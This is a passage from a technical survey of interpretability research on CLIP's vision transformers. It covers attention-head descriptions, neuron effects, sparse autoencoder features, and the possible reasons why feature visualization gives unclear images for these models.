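In ViT-L/14, the four layers have 64 attention heads in total. To describe a head, the researchers recorded its contributions for many images and compared them with a pool of 3,498 sentences. A program picks the sentence whose vector best accounts for the differences between the contributions, subtracts the component along that vector from each contribution, and searches again. Suppose a head contributes (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images. A sentence with the vector (1, 0) accounts for 18 of the total squared length of 20, so the program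 picks it first. After the subtraction, only the second entry varies, so the program next picks a sentence with the vector (0, 1).

Many of the resulting lists had an obvious theme. One head's top sentences were about colours, another's about shapes, and another's about places such as Cyprus and the Arizona desert. With 60 sentences per head and everything outside the last four attention layers ablated, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy.

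The themes also predicted the effect of removing certain heads. CLIP often misclassifies water birds on land backgrounds and land birds on water backgrounds. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads that tracked places, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. When they ablated ten random heads instead, the best of five trials reached 57.7%.

CLIP's ViTs therefore separate some concepts internally. But a head that tracks places is more like the ResNets' whole family of region neurons than like a neuron for one region, and some heads had no clear theme. The researchers also added sentences to the pool for patterns they had already noticed, which made those themes easier to find.

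### What a feed-forward neuron contributes

The neurons of the feed-forward layers can still matter, because later attention layers pass on what these neurons add to the tokens. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculated the effect along this route, mainly for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They studied the same hidden neurons for which Ghiasi and colleagues had optimized images. The effect of neuron n on the image vector is

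φₙ = Σ (pᵢ aᵢ) P W wₙ

where pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and aᵢ is the weight that a later head gives to this token when it updates the class token. The vector wₙ is what the neuron adds to a token per unit of activation, W is the head's learned matrix, and P is the final map to the image vector. The sum runs over all tokens and all heads in later layers. Bu and Gandelsman's formula for the ResNets has the same form, but there the neuron passes through only one attention layer.

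Gandelsman and colleagues ablated this effect for all the neurons in a layer at once. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. For layer 9, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%, compared with the roughly 63% that Radford and colleagues had reported for the intact model. Replacing the activations themselves with averages blocks every route to the output, yet accuracy fell only to 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing activations. Those parts can't compensate when only the calculated effect is ablated.

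If a neuron stands for one concept, it should matter for few images and always push the output in roughly the same direction. Each neuron did have a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Restricting each neuron's effect to a single direction also barely changed the accuracy, although for layer 9 this direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variance in the effects.

However, one direction can match several unrelated captions. The researchers approximated each direction as a weighted sum of up to 128 text vectors. Neuron 4 in layer 9 matched falling snow, extreme weather, "frost" and "advent", which could all belong to a winter neuron. But neuron 2914 in the same layer matched stretch limousines, pinstripe suits, "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats.

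If the direction of such a neuron is (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors for "yacht" and "cabriolet" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit of the neuron's effect raises the score of "yacht" by 0.6 and that of "cabriolet" by 0.8. When a photograph of a yacht activates the neuron, the score of "cabriolet" rises more than that of "yacht", and other neurons have to correct the error.

Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to make CLIP misclassify images. They looked for words that shared neurons with a wrong class, then had an image generator draw the right class together with the things these words describe. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 dog pictures as "deer" rather than "dog", compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. In four similar tests, CLIP misclassified between 5.3 and 8.0 of 100 pictures, which is few but more than with any comparison method. The text descriptions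 therefore reveal something about how the model classifies images.

It is unclear how many neurons are polysemantic, because the researchers published descriptions of only eight. A long description doesn't prove that a neuron encodes many concepts, because 128 text vectors in a 512-dimensional space can approximate many directions that have no particular meaning. The results are also mixed on how many neurons CLIP uses to represent a concept. To outline an object in a photograph, the researchers averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons that best matched its name. But when they used the descriptions of active neurons to find words for an image, the best word usually came from only one or two neurons.

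*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) also reports mixed units, on weaker evidence. The researchers showed 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes to ViT-L/14 and examined the 24,576 outputs of its feed-forward layers, not the hidden neurons. One output in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Circles and squares might share a property that triggers it, such as a compact outline. Some of the combinations they found could also be accidental, because they judged each output by its top 30 pictures and then kept the most selective outputs. They suspect that mixed units cause CLIP to confuse which colour belongs to which shape, but describe the correlation as weak.

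Gradient ascent on a neuron like number 2914 might produce an image of a car, a boat or a mixture of the two, while the winter neuron could give a recognizable scene. Optimizing images for all eight neurons would take little compute and would test whether unclear images come mainly from polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse features in every layer

If concepts correspond to directions rather than to single entries of a token, sparse autoencoders should find clearer units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares three Base-size ViTs: an ImageNet classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP's ViT-B/16. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the tokens at each layer, using ImageNet photographs. They chose an autoencoder that keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of one that penalizes active entries. They set k and the dictionary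 size so that the reconstruction missed less than 15% of the variance.

They interpreted each sparse feature by looking at the real images and patches that activated it most. They didn't use optimized images because earlier work had found them less helpful than real ones and harder to interpret in ViTs. The patches were important because a feature in an early layer may respond to just one patch of an image.

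In a blind test, the researchers and 16 people with no background in the field rated a random mixture of sparse features and ordinary neurons. Both groups found the sparse features significantly more interpretable in every layer. The ordinary neurons seem to have been the entries of the tokens themselves, so the test provides little evidence about the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers. But the result is consistent with that of Ghiasi and colleagues, who failed to get clear images from the narrower parts of the network.

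The researchers then sorted about 6,600 features, 200 per layer and roughly 2,200 per model, into 11 categories, including colour, object, position and "uninterpretable". CLIP's features followed a similar pattern to the classifier's, with simple properties such as colours and lines in early layers and more objects and other meaningful categories in later ones.

For a photograph of a mobile phone, the researchers traced CLIP's features from a uniform blue surface in layer 3 to a keypad in layer 6, a device with buttons in layer 7 and a communication device in layer 9. The feature for devices with buttons also appeared for an oscilloscope, which supports its label because an oscilloscope looks quite different from a phone.

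#### Curves and positions

Labels for simple features are easier to test. The researchers drew curves at many angles and found that each of the classifier's curve features responded most strongly to a particular angle. Together, the features covered all angles. The researchers also found a curve feature in layer 3 of CLIP that combines features for lines at different angles, much as curve detectors in GoogLeNet do.

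The researchers looked for position features by calculating the mutual information between a feature's activity and the position of the patch. The mutual information is zero if the feature is active equally often at every position. For a 14 × 14 grid, a feature that is always active in the bottom row and never elsewhere would score about 0.26, well above their threshold of 0.05. One position feature in CLIP responds near the bottom of the image. It and an object feature together activate a feature for the background at the bottom.

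A third possible reason for an unclear optimized image is that the feature responds to a patch's position. A ViT adds a position vector to each patch's token, so such a feature can activate regardless of what the pixels show. Optimizing the pixels may then produce nothing recognizable, even though the feature is easy to describe.

### Measuring how clear a feature is

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a score instead of individual ratings. The researchers trained autoencoders on the 1,024-entry class token of ViT-L/14@336, with dictionaries of up to 65,536 features. A unit's score is the average DINOv2 similarity across all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's activations on the two images.

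Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a ruler. A unit with activations of 1, 1 and 0 for the three images scores 0.9. With activations of 1, 0.5 and 1, the score is (0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1)/2 = 0.3. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give any rarely active feature a score near zero, so the reported scores must use the weighted average.)

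The highest scores that the researchers found with one common type of autoencoder were:

| Layer | Original entries | Dictionary as large as the layer | 4 times as large | 16 times as large | 64 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Final projection | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The score agrees reasonably well with human judgement. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, they chose the set with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 93.5% for pairs with very different scores.

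But the table exaggerates how much clearer the sparse features are. It shows only the best unit in each case, and a larger dictionary offers more chances for a high score. A feature that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The score also rescales activations to run from 0 to 1, which gives most images a weight of zero for a sparse feature, but often around 0.5 for an original entry that takes both positive and negative values. Some of the difference in scores therefore reflects how rarely a unit is active rather than how similar its top-activating images are.

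Steering experiments on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder, provide a different kind of evidence. Fixing the activation of one sparse feature in that encoder could make LLaVA mention a concept that wasn't in the image or ignore one that was. The features thus affect what a later model does with CLIP's output, though this doesn't show how CLIP itself uses them to match images to captions.

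### Features for both a word and a thing

The ResNets' multimodal neurons respond both to a picture of a spider and to the written word "spider". The sparse-feature studies were poorly suited to finding an equivalent in the ViTs, because their autoencoders were trained on ImageNet, which contains few pictures of isolated words. Such a feature would also get a lower similarity score than one that responded only to photographs of spiders, because a photograph of a spider looks nothing like the word.

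The closest evidence is an attention head in ViT-L/14 that Gandelsman and colleagues described with sentences such as "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3". The head therefore seems to represent both the number of things in a picture and written numerals, although each sentence describes a separate direction and no single direction has to respond to both. The same model has another head whose top sentences all mention single letters, so CLIP may process some writing separately from objects.

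For a direct test, researchers could show the encoder photographs, drawings and written names of the same things, and look for sparse features that respond to all three. The code and weights of PatchSAE, an autoencoder from *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), are public, so they could start without training a new one. If they found no such feature, they would have to repeat the test with an autoencoder trained on images that include writing.

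### Are the features what the model uses?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also measures how much of a model's decision can be explained by a circuit, a small set of units, chosen layer by layer, that together produce a class score. The researchers estimated the importance of each connection from gradients. If a feature is 3 above its median, each increase of 1 in that feature raises a later feature by 0.5, and each increase of 1 in the later feature raises the class score by 2, the connection has an importance of 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

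They kept the most important units and set all others to their median values. Faithfulness is the share of the original class score that remains, after subtracting the score with every unit at its median. Averaged over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 images, it was:

| Units in the circuit | Classifier ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Most important neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
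| Random sparse features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Most important sparse features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In the classifier, the most important neurons preserved most of the score, but in CLIP they did little better than random neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) likewise found connected neurons with a shared theme in a ViT-B/32 classifier. In one example, earlier neurons responded to round patterns on balls and flowers, and later ones to round objects such as cherry tomatoes. Concepts may therefore correspond to single neurons less often in CLIP than in a classifier.

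The comparison favours sparse features, however, because most of them are zero for any given image, and removing those changes nothing. If 50 of 5,000 features were active, a circuit with 1% of the features could contain all 50. A circuit with 1% of a token's 768 entries would contain only about eight and leave out the rest, nearly all of which would be active. The 82.3% result shows that a few sparse features carry most of the information behind a decision, but not that each one represents a concept.

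#### Could the autoencoder create the concepts?

A sparse autoencoder always describes its input as a combination of a few features, whether or not the model works that way. In the case of the curve features, suppose a ViT represents the angle of a curve as a continuous quantity. An autoencoder with 12 curve features might assign each one a range of 30 degrees, while one with 24 might assign each 15 degrees. Both sets of features would cover all angles and pass the test with synthetic curves. The boundaries between features would come from the autoencoder, even though the information about angles came from the ViT. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* acknowledges that sparse autoencoders have limitations and cites work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

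A clear label may also leave out part of what a feature does. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a "Contextual Dependency Score" to measure the "information scope" of sparse features in several CLIP encoders, separately from what those features represent.

The objection weakens the case for any particular list of features more than it weakens the case that CLIP's ViTs represent concepts. The descriptions of heads and hidden neurons did not depend on sparse autoencoders, and they predicted how removing heads or adding objects to a picture would change the model's answers. These methods could still miss concepts that are absent from their pools of text, but their results make it unlikely that all the structure is an artifact of the autoencoders.

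The same evidence helps explain the unclear images. For single entries of a token, the choice of unit is probably a large part of the problem. This fits the results of Yamauchi and colleagues, who optimized images for a ViT classifier and produced the intended class far more often by targeting sparse features than by targeting token entries. The explanation is less certain for CLIP's hidden neurons, because some seem to represent one theme and others several.

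## Is the backbone the cause, or size, training or tuning?

Most clear images of single CLIP neurons come from ResNets, so the ViT backbone is a plausible cause of unclear images. But Goh and colleagues, who made the ResNet images, also found it "challenging to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models" and could not explain why.

They do not name these models, which were probably ResNets too. They describe CLIP's image side as a ResNet, take their neuron families from the final convolutional layer of four models, and call RN50x4 "mid-sized". RN50x4 is the third largest of the five ResNets that Radford and colleagues trained, so the difficult models were most likely RN50x16 and RN50x64, which use roughly 16 and 64 times the compute of a ResNet-50. If so, images can get worse as the model grows, even when the backbone is still a ResNet.

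Goh and colleagues also found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, so an unclear optimized image doesn't show that a neuron lacks a concept. They mention the difficulty of getting clear images only in passing, without examples or a failure rate. Outsiders could not check this at the time because OpenAI released only RN50x4 and RN101 with the article and was still deciding whether to release large versions. The weights of RN50x16 and RN50x64 have since become public, so anyone can now try the visualizations again.

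Even then, "size" would cover depth, width and image resolution, because OpenAI increased all three together when it enlarged the ResNet-50. An image for RN50x4 has 288 × 288 × 3 = 248,832 adjustable numbers, while one for RN50x64, at 448 × 448 pixels, has 602,112.

### Patches and global attention

If the ViT's design causes the difficulty, ViT classifiers should be as hard to visualize as CLIP's ViTs, and even deep, modern convolutional networks should be easier.

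With the ordinary method, ViT classifiers are as hard to visualize as CLIP ViTs. Zimmermann and colleagues got no coherent images from either of their ViTs, a classifier and a CLIP model. But modern convolutional networks aren't clearly easier. When Fel and colleagues used the older Fourier method, other networks classified the images for a modern ResNet as the intended class about as rarely as they did the images for a ViT.

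A difference between the backbones appeared only with the newer method, MACO, which helped the ResNet much more than the ViT. This is weaker evidence for a backbone effect than it looks, because all six networks used to evaluate the images were convolutional and may have more in common with a ResNet than with a ViT. Their recognition rates also varied much more for the ViT's images (48% to 84%) than for the ResNet's (82% to 97%). A fair comparison would also use ViTs to evaluate the images.

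Global attention could make ViTs harder to visualize because it lets a neuron's response at one patch depend on pixels anywhere in the image. In trained ViTs, however, neurons mostly respond to the relevant part of a photograph until the last block. Ghiasi and colleagues also applied their method to 38 ViT variants, including Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and ConViT, which biases attention toward convolution-like behaviour. If global attention were the main obstacle, these two designs should give noticeably clearer images than a plain ViT. Ghiasi and colleagues present the variants as evidence that the method works broadly and do not rank them, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

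Two of their other findings count against the explanation. Their ViT images had consistently better backgrounds than images from convolutional networks, and ViTs depended far less than convolutional networks on fine detail when classifying photographs. The second finding is compatible with the excess of fine detail that Fel and colleagues measured in images optimized for a ViT, although the two seem to conflict.

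Suppose a neuron's activation is b + 2h, where b is the strength of a broad shape and h that of a fine pattern. If b reaches 10 in photographs but h never exceeds 0.1, removing the fine pattern lowers the activation by at most 0.2, so fine detail barely affects the neuron in practice. But gradient ascent can raise h above 0.1, and each unit of h raises the activation twice as much as a unit of b, so the optimized image fills with fine patterns.

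### Narrow token vectors

Ghiasi and colleagues suggested that images for keys, queries and values failed because too many concepts share 768 entries. Convolutional layers of similar width should then fail too, but GoogLeNet's don't. Several of its middle layers have only 512 channels, and feature visualization works best on GoogLeNet.

A wide layer also doesn't guarantee clear images. Zimmermann and colleagues used the wide feed-forward layers, as Ghiasi and colleagues advised, but got incoherent images until they added large-scale noise.

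A more likely reason is that no non-linearity acts on the individual entries of keys, queries and values, whereas GoogLeNet's 512 channels have just passed through a ReLU. CLIP's ResNets could be used to test directly whether width matters, because each block reduces the number of channels to a quarter, applies a ReLU and then expands it again. If the narrow channels gave images as clear as the wide ones, width would not be the problem.

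### Depth and size

Depth is a better-supported explanation. Fel and colleagues suspect that the Fourier method's preference for broad shapes stops working when a network is too deep. Suppose, for example, that the method gives broad shapes a tenfold advantage, and each layer strengthens the gradient for fine patterns by 10% relative to that for broad shapes. After 16 layers, fine patterns have gained a factor of 1.1¹⁶ ≈ 4.6, so broad shapes still dominate. After 50 layers, the factor is about 117, and fine patterns dominate. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a method could work well on one network and fail on a deeper one without any other change.

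The number of parameters matters less. Fel and colleagues saw excess fine detail in the optimized images for modern networks but not for VGG, even though VGG16 has about 138 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has about 26 million.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found no benefit from size in models ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). People's scores with optimized images tended to fall as the models' ImageNet accuracy rose, while their scores with real images showed no such trend. Something about more accurate networks may therefore make them harder to visualize. But accuracy rises with depth, newer designs and better training, so the cause can't be determined from this trend.

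This experiment also has limited power to detect an effect of size. The researchers planned for about 84 neurons per model because that was roughly enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. They could easily have missed a difference of five points. And 89 million parameters is well below the range in which Goh and colleagues probably had trouble. For comparison, ViT-L/14's image encoder has about 304 million.

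The only evidence for ViT-L/14 is zer0int's images and informal descriptions. They suggest that many neurons in the middle layers give recognizable pictures, and so that a large ViT can be visualized. It is unknown whether ViT-L/14 is harder to visualize than ViT-B/16.

### Training data and objective

OpenAI trained its ResNets and ViTs on the same 400 million image-text pairs with the same contrastive objective, so neither the data nor the objective can explain a difference between these backbones unless ResNets and ViTs respond differently to the same training.

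Training could still affect how clear the images are for both backbones. Training on captions might give neurons broader subjects, which are harder to show in one picture. Zimmermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with CLIP's, and most of the differences between models were not significant when they used optimized images. Training on captions apparently neither solved the problem of unclear images nor made it much worse.

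However, the two ResNets differ in architecture as well as training. CLIP's version averages neighbouring positions before a convolution skips any of them, and it ends with attention pooling. Olah and colleagues suspected that skipping positions is one source of the noise in optimized images, so the averaging could give CLIP's ResNets a small advantage unrelated to captions. CLIP's training set is also larger, with 400 million images compared with about one million.

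Large-scale training might also make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones, as Zimmermann and colleagues conclude from their scores with real images. The reputation of CLIP's ResNets comes almost entirely from the last convolutional layer, where this gain in interpretability should be largest, while the ViT results come from layers throughout the network.

The contrastive part of the training seems unnecessary for such neurons. Goh and colleagues looked at a version of CLIP from earlier experiments that had learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images, and found its features "pretty similar". This is only an impression, but it suggests that the broad concepts come from the captions themselves.

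The ViT results also suggest that training mainly affects what the neurons represent. Ghiasi and colleagues got recognizable images from ViT classifiers too, and Ramtoula and colleagues got different kinds of patterns from ViTs of the same size that were trained differently.

### Settings tuned on GoogLeNet

Researchers developed the standard recipe on GoogLeNet, so other networks start at a disadvantage. If poor tuning is the cause, a careful search for better settings should produce clear images without changing the network.

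Zimmermann and colleagues found that the usual settings transfer badly. The best number of steps and strength of the diversity term depended on the model and the neuron's position in it, and sometimes differed between two neurons in the same layer. They therefore searched for settings separately for each neuron, and each batch of images took 2 to 90 minutes on a GPU.

Even after this search, people learned much less from the optimized images than from real ones. But the search covered only two settings and kept the basic setup of transformations and Fourier coordinates. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reconsider every choice in the method.

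Larger changes to the method have had larger effects. The noise that Ghiasi and colleagues used turned incoherent ViT images into recognizable ones, and MACO more than doubled the recognition rate for the modern ResNet, so at least part of the difficulty lies in the method. Zimmermann and colleagues dismissed the noise as a random search, but a random search can produce a recognizable picture only if that picture activates the neuron. Their objection is more about how the images arise than whether the neuron responds to them.

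### High-norm tokens

In large ViTs, a few patch tokens develop far larger norms (vector lengths) than the others, a pattern with no obvious counterpart in a ResNet. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which describes a large-scale CLIP training project, reports that these outlier tokens make up about 2% of the sequence and have norms about ten times as high as usual at the output. They emerge around the middle layers, and only in sufficiently large ViTs after long training.

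The usual interpretation is that the network uses these tokens for its own computations instead of to describe their patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) gave the network extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. Training with registers removed the outliers from an OpenCLIP model, DINOv2 and the classifier DeiT-III. In *Xray-Visual Models*, registers changed accuracy by only 0.3% on ImageNet and 0.8% on a video benchmark, so a model can perform well with or without outliers.

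Outliers could harm feature visualization because the objective adds up a neuron's value over all patches. ViT-L/14 divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches, so if 2% are outliers, there are about five. Suppose one entry of the token has a value of 10 in each of the five outliers and 0.1 in each of the other 251 patches. The outliers then contribute 50 to the sum, and the other patches contribute only 25.1. Gradient ascent would mostly change the image in ways that affect the five outlier tokens, which contain little information about their own patches.

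The effect should be weaker for the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layer, because CLIP's ViTs normalize each token before this layer, which removes the difference in length. But the outliers still point in an unusual direction, and a neuron that responds to this direction would be hard to visualize for reasons unrelated to any visible concept.

If outliers were the cause, images should get worse from the middle layers onward, larger ViTs should suffer more, and registers should help. The first prediction fits poorly with the existing results. Ghiasi and colleagues' images for keys, queries and values already failed in early layers, before outliers normally emerge, and zer0int recommends layers in the second half of ViT-L/14. Outliers also can't explain any trouble with large ResNets. They may make some ViT images worse, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

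A better test is now possible without training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies neurons that produce the outliers and shows that activating them at another position moves the high norms there. Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image gives clearer attention maps and performance comparable to that of models trained with registers. Researchers could optimize images for the same neurons of a CLIP ViT before and after this change. Because the weights stay the same, any improvement in the images would come from moving the outliers.

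Such a test would have to define outliers carefully. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which re-examines the question across architectures, counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. A fixed percentage always selects some tokens, even in a model whose norms are all similar. The study also uses checks that don't depend on the norm alone, such as whether a token contains information about its position or the content of its patch. These checks are more relevant to feature visualization, because a high-norm token that still described its patch would do less harm to the image.

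### Comparisons that change one factor

Most of the evidence comes from comparing networks that differ in several ways. The table lists comparisons that change one main factor, as far as existing models allow, and shows whether anyone has made them with optimized images of inner neurons.

| Factor | Models | Status | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a CLIP ResNet | RN50x4 and larger ResNets | Partly done | Goh and colleagues report trouble with the largest models, without figures |
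| Size of a CLIP ViT | ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | Partly done | Pictures exist for both, but no common score |
| Training of a ResNet | ResNet-50 classifier and CLIP ResNet-50 | Done | Zimmermann and colleagues found mostly insignificant differences between models |
| Training of a ViT | ViT-B classifier and CLIP ViT-B | Partly done | Researchers compared optimized images by eye; the human test used only real images |
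| Newer convolutional design | ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B classifiers | Done | The newer design brought no improvement |
| Backbone, on OpenAI's data | RN50 and ViT-B/32 | Not found | Only DeepDream pictures of both backbones |
| Backbone, on public data | OpenCLIP ResNet and ViT | Not found | |
| Attention or convolution | OpenCLIP ConvNeXt and ViT | Not found | |
| High-norm tokens | One CLIP ViT with and without registers | Not found | |

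Failing to find suitable images does not show that nobody has made them, especially for the OpenCLIP models. Published work on those models is scattered, and a brief search could easily miss a repository or an appendix that contains some.

The comparison with ConvNeXt would be the most informative. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, borrows many details from the ViT but has no attention. It starts by cutting the image into separate patches, and its blocks widen each position's vector fourfold, apply GELU and narrow it again. If a CLIP ConvNeXt gave clear images where a similar ViT did not, global attention would become the leading explanation. If both gave equally poor images, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the patches, the depth or the scale of training.

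OpenCLIP already includes two suitable models, a ConvNeXt-Base and a ViT-B/16, both trained on LAION-400M. Their backbones are almost the same size, with about 89 and 86 million parameters. A study could randomly select the same number of neurons from each, choose the settings by the same procedure and test whether people can predict the neurons' responses.

So far, the only ConvNeXt results are for classifiers. *VITAL* made images for the output classes of a ConvNeXt-Base, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested its inner neurons. In their experiment, both ConvNeXt-Base and the ViTs scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network. The drop is hard to attribute to attention, because it also appears in a new convolutional network. However, the difference was small, and for the ViTs it was measured only with real images.

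Judging by these comparisons, depth and unsuitable methods are more likely causes than the backbone itself. Both can explain why older methods failed on a modern ResNet as well as on ViTs, and depth might also explain the trouble with the largest CLIP models. The ViT's design could still have its own effect, because nobody has compared the two backbones with the same method, training data and size.

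### How much of the difference is effort?

Researchers studied CLIP's ResNets far more than its ViTs. According to the contributions listed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, much of the work went into tools. Gabriel Goh developed the faceted objective, the search for matching captions and a way to search for neurons by concept. Michael Petrov scaled up the collection of dataset examples, and he and Goh moved Microscope to different software so that it could display CLIP. Shan Carter made maps of the neurons, and Ludwig Schubert and Nick Cammarata worked on shared infrastructure.

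The team also had images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data. Someone studying a ViT with only ImageNet images could miss a multimodal neuron even if its optimized image were clear.

The 2021 article and *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* each had eight authors, so team size does not explain the difference. But the OpenAI team concentrated on CLIP, while Ghiasi and colleagues covered dozens of ViTs, and CLIP was only one of their topics. Much of the later work on ViT-L/14 comes from one programmer.

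Differences in research effort can therefore explain a good deal of the imbalance in published results. They probably explain why the literature lacks a survey of a ViT layer, tests with drawn words and a faceted objective for ViTs. Filling these gaps doesn't require a technical breakthrough, and the 2021 methods could mostly be carried over.

Tuning is a weaker explanation for the poor images themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted their settings for every neuron, but the images for CLIP's ResNet-50 still helped people much less than photographs did. The team that had succeeded with RN50x4 also had trouble with the largest CLIP models, using the same tools and data.
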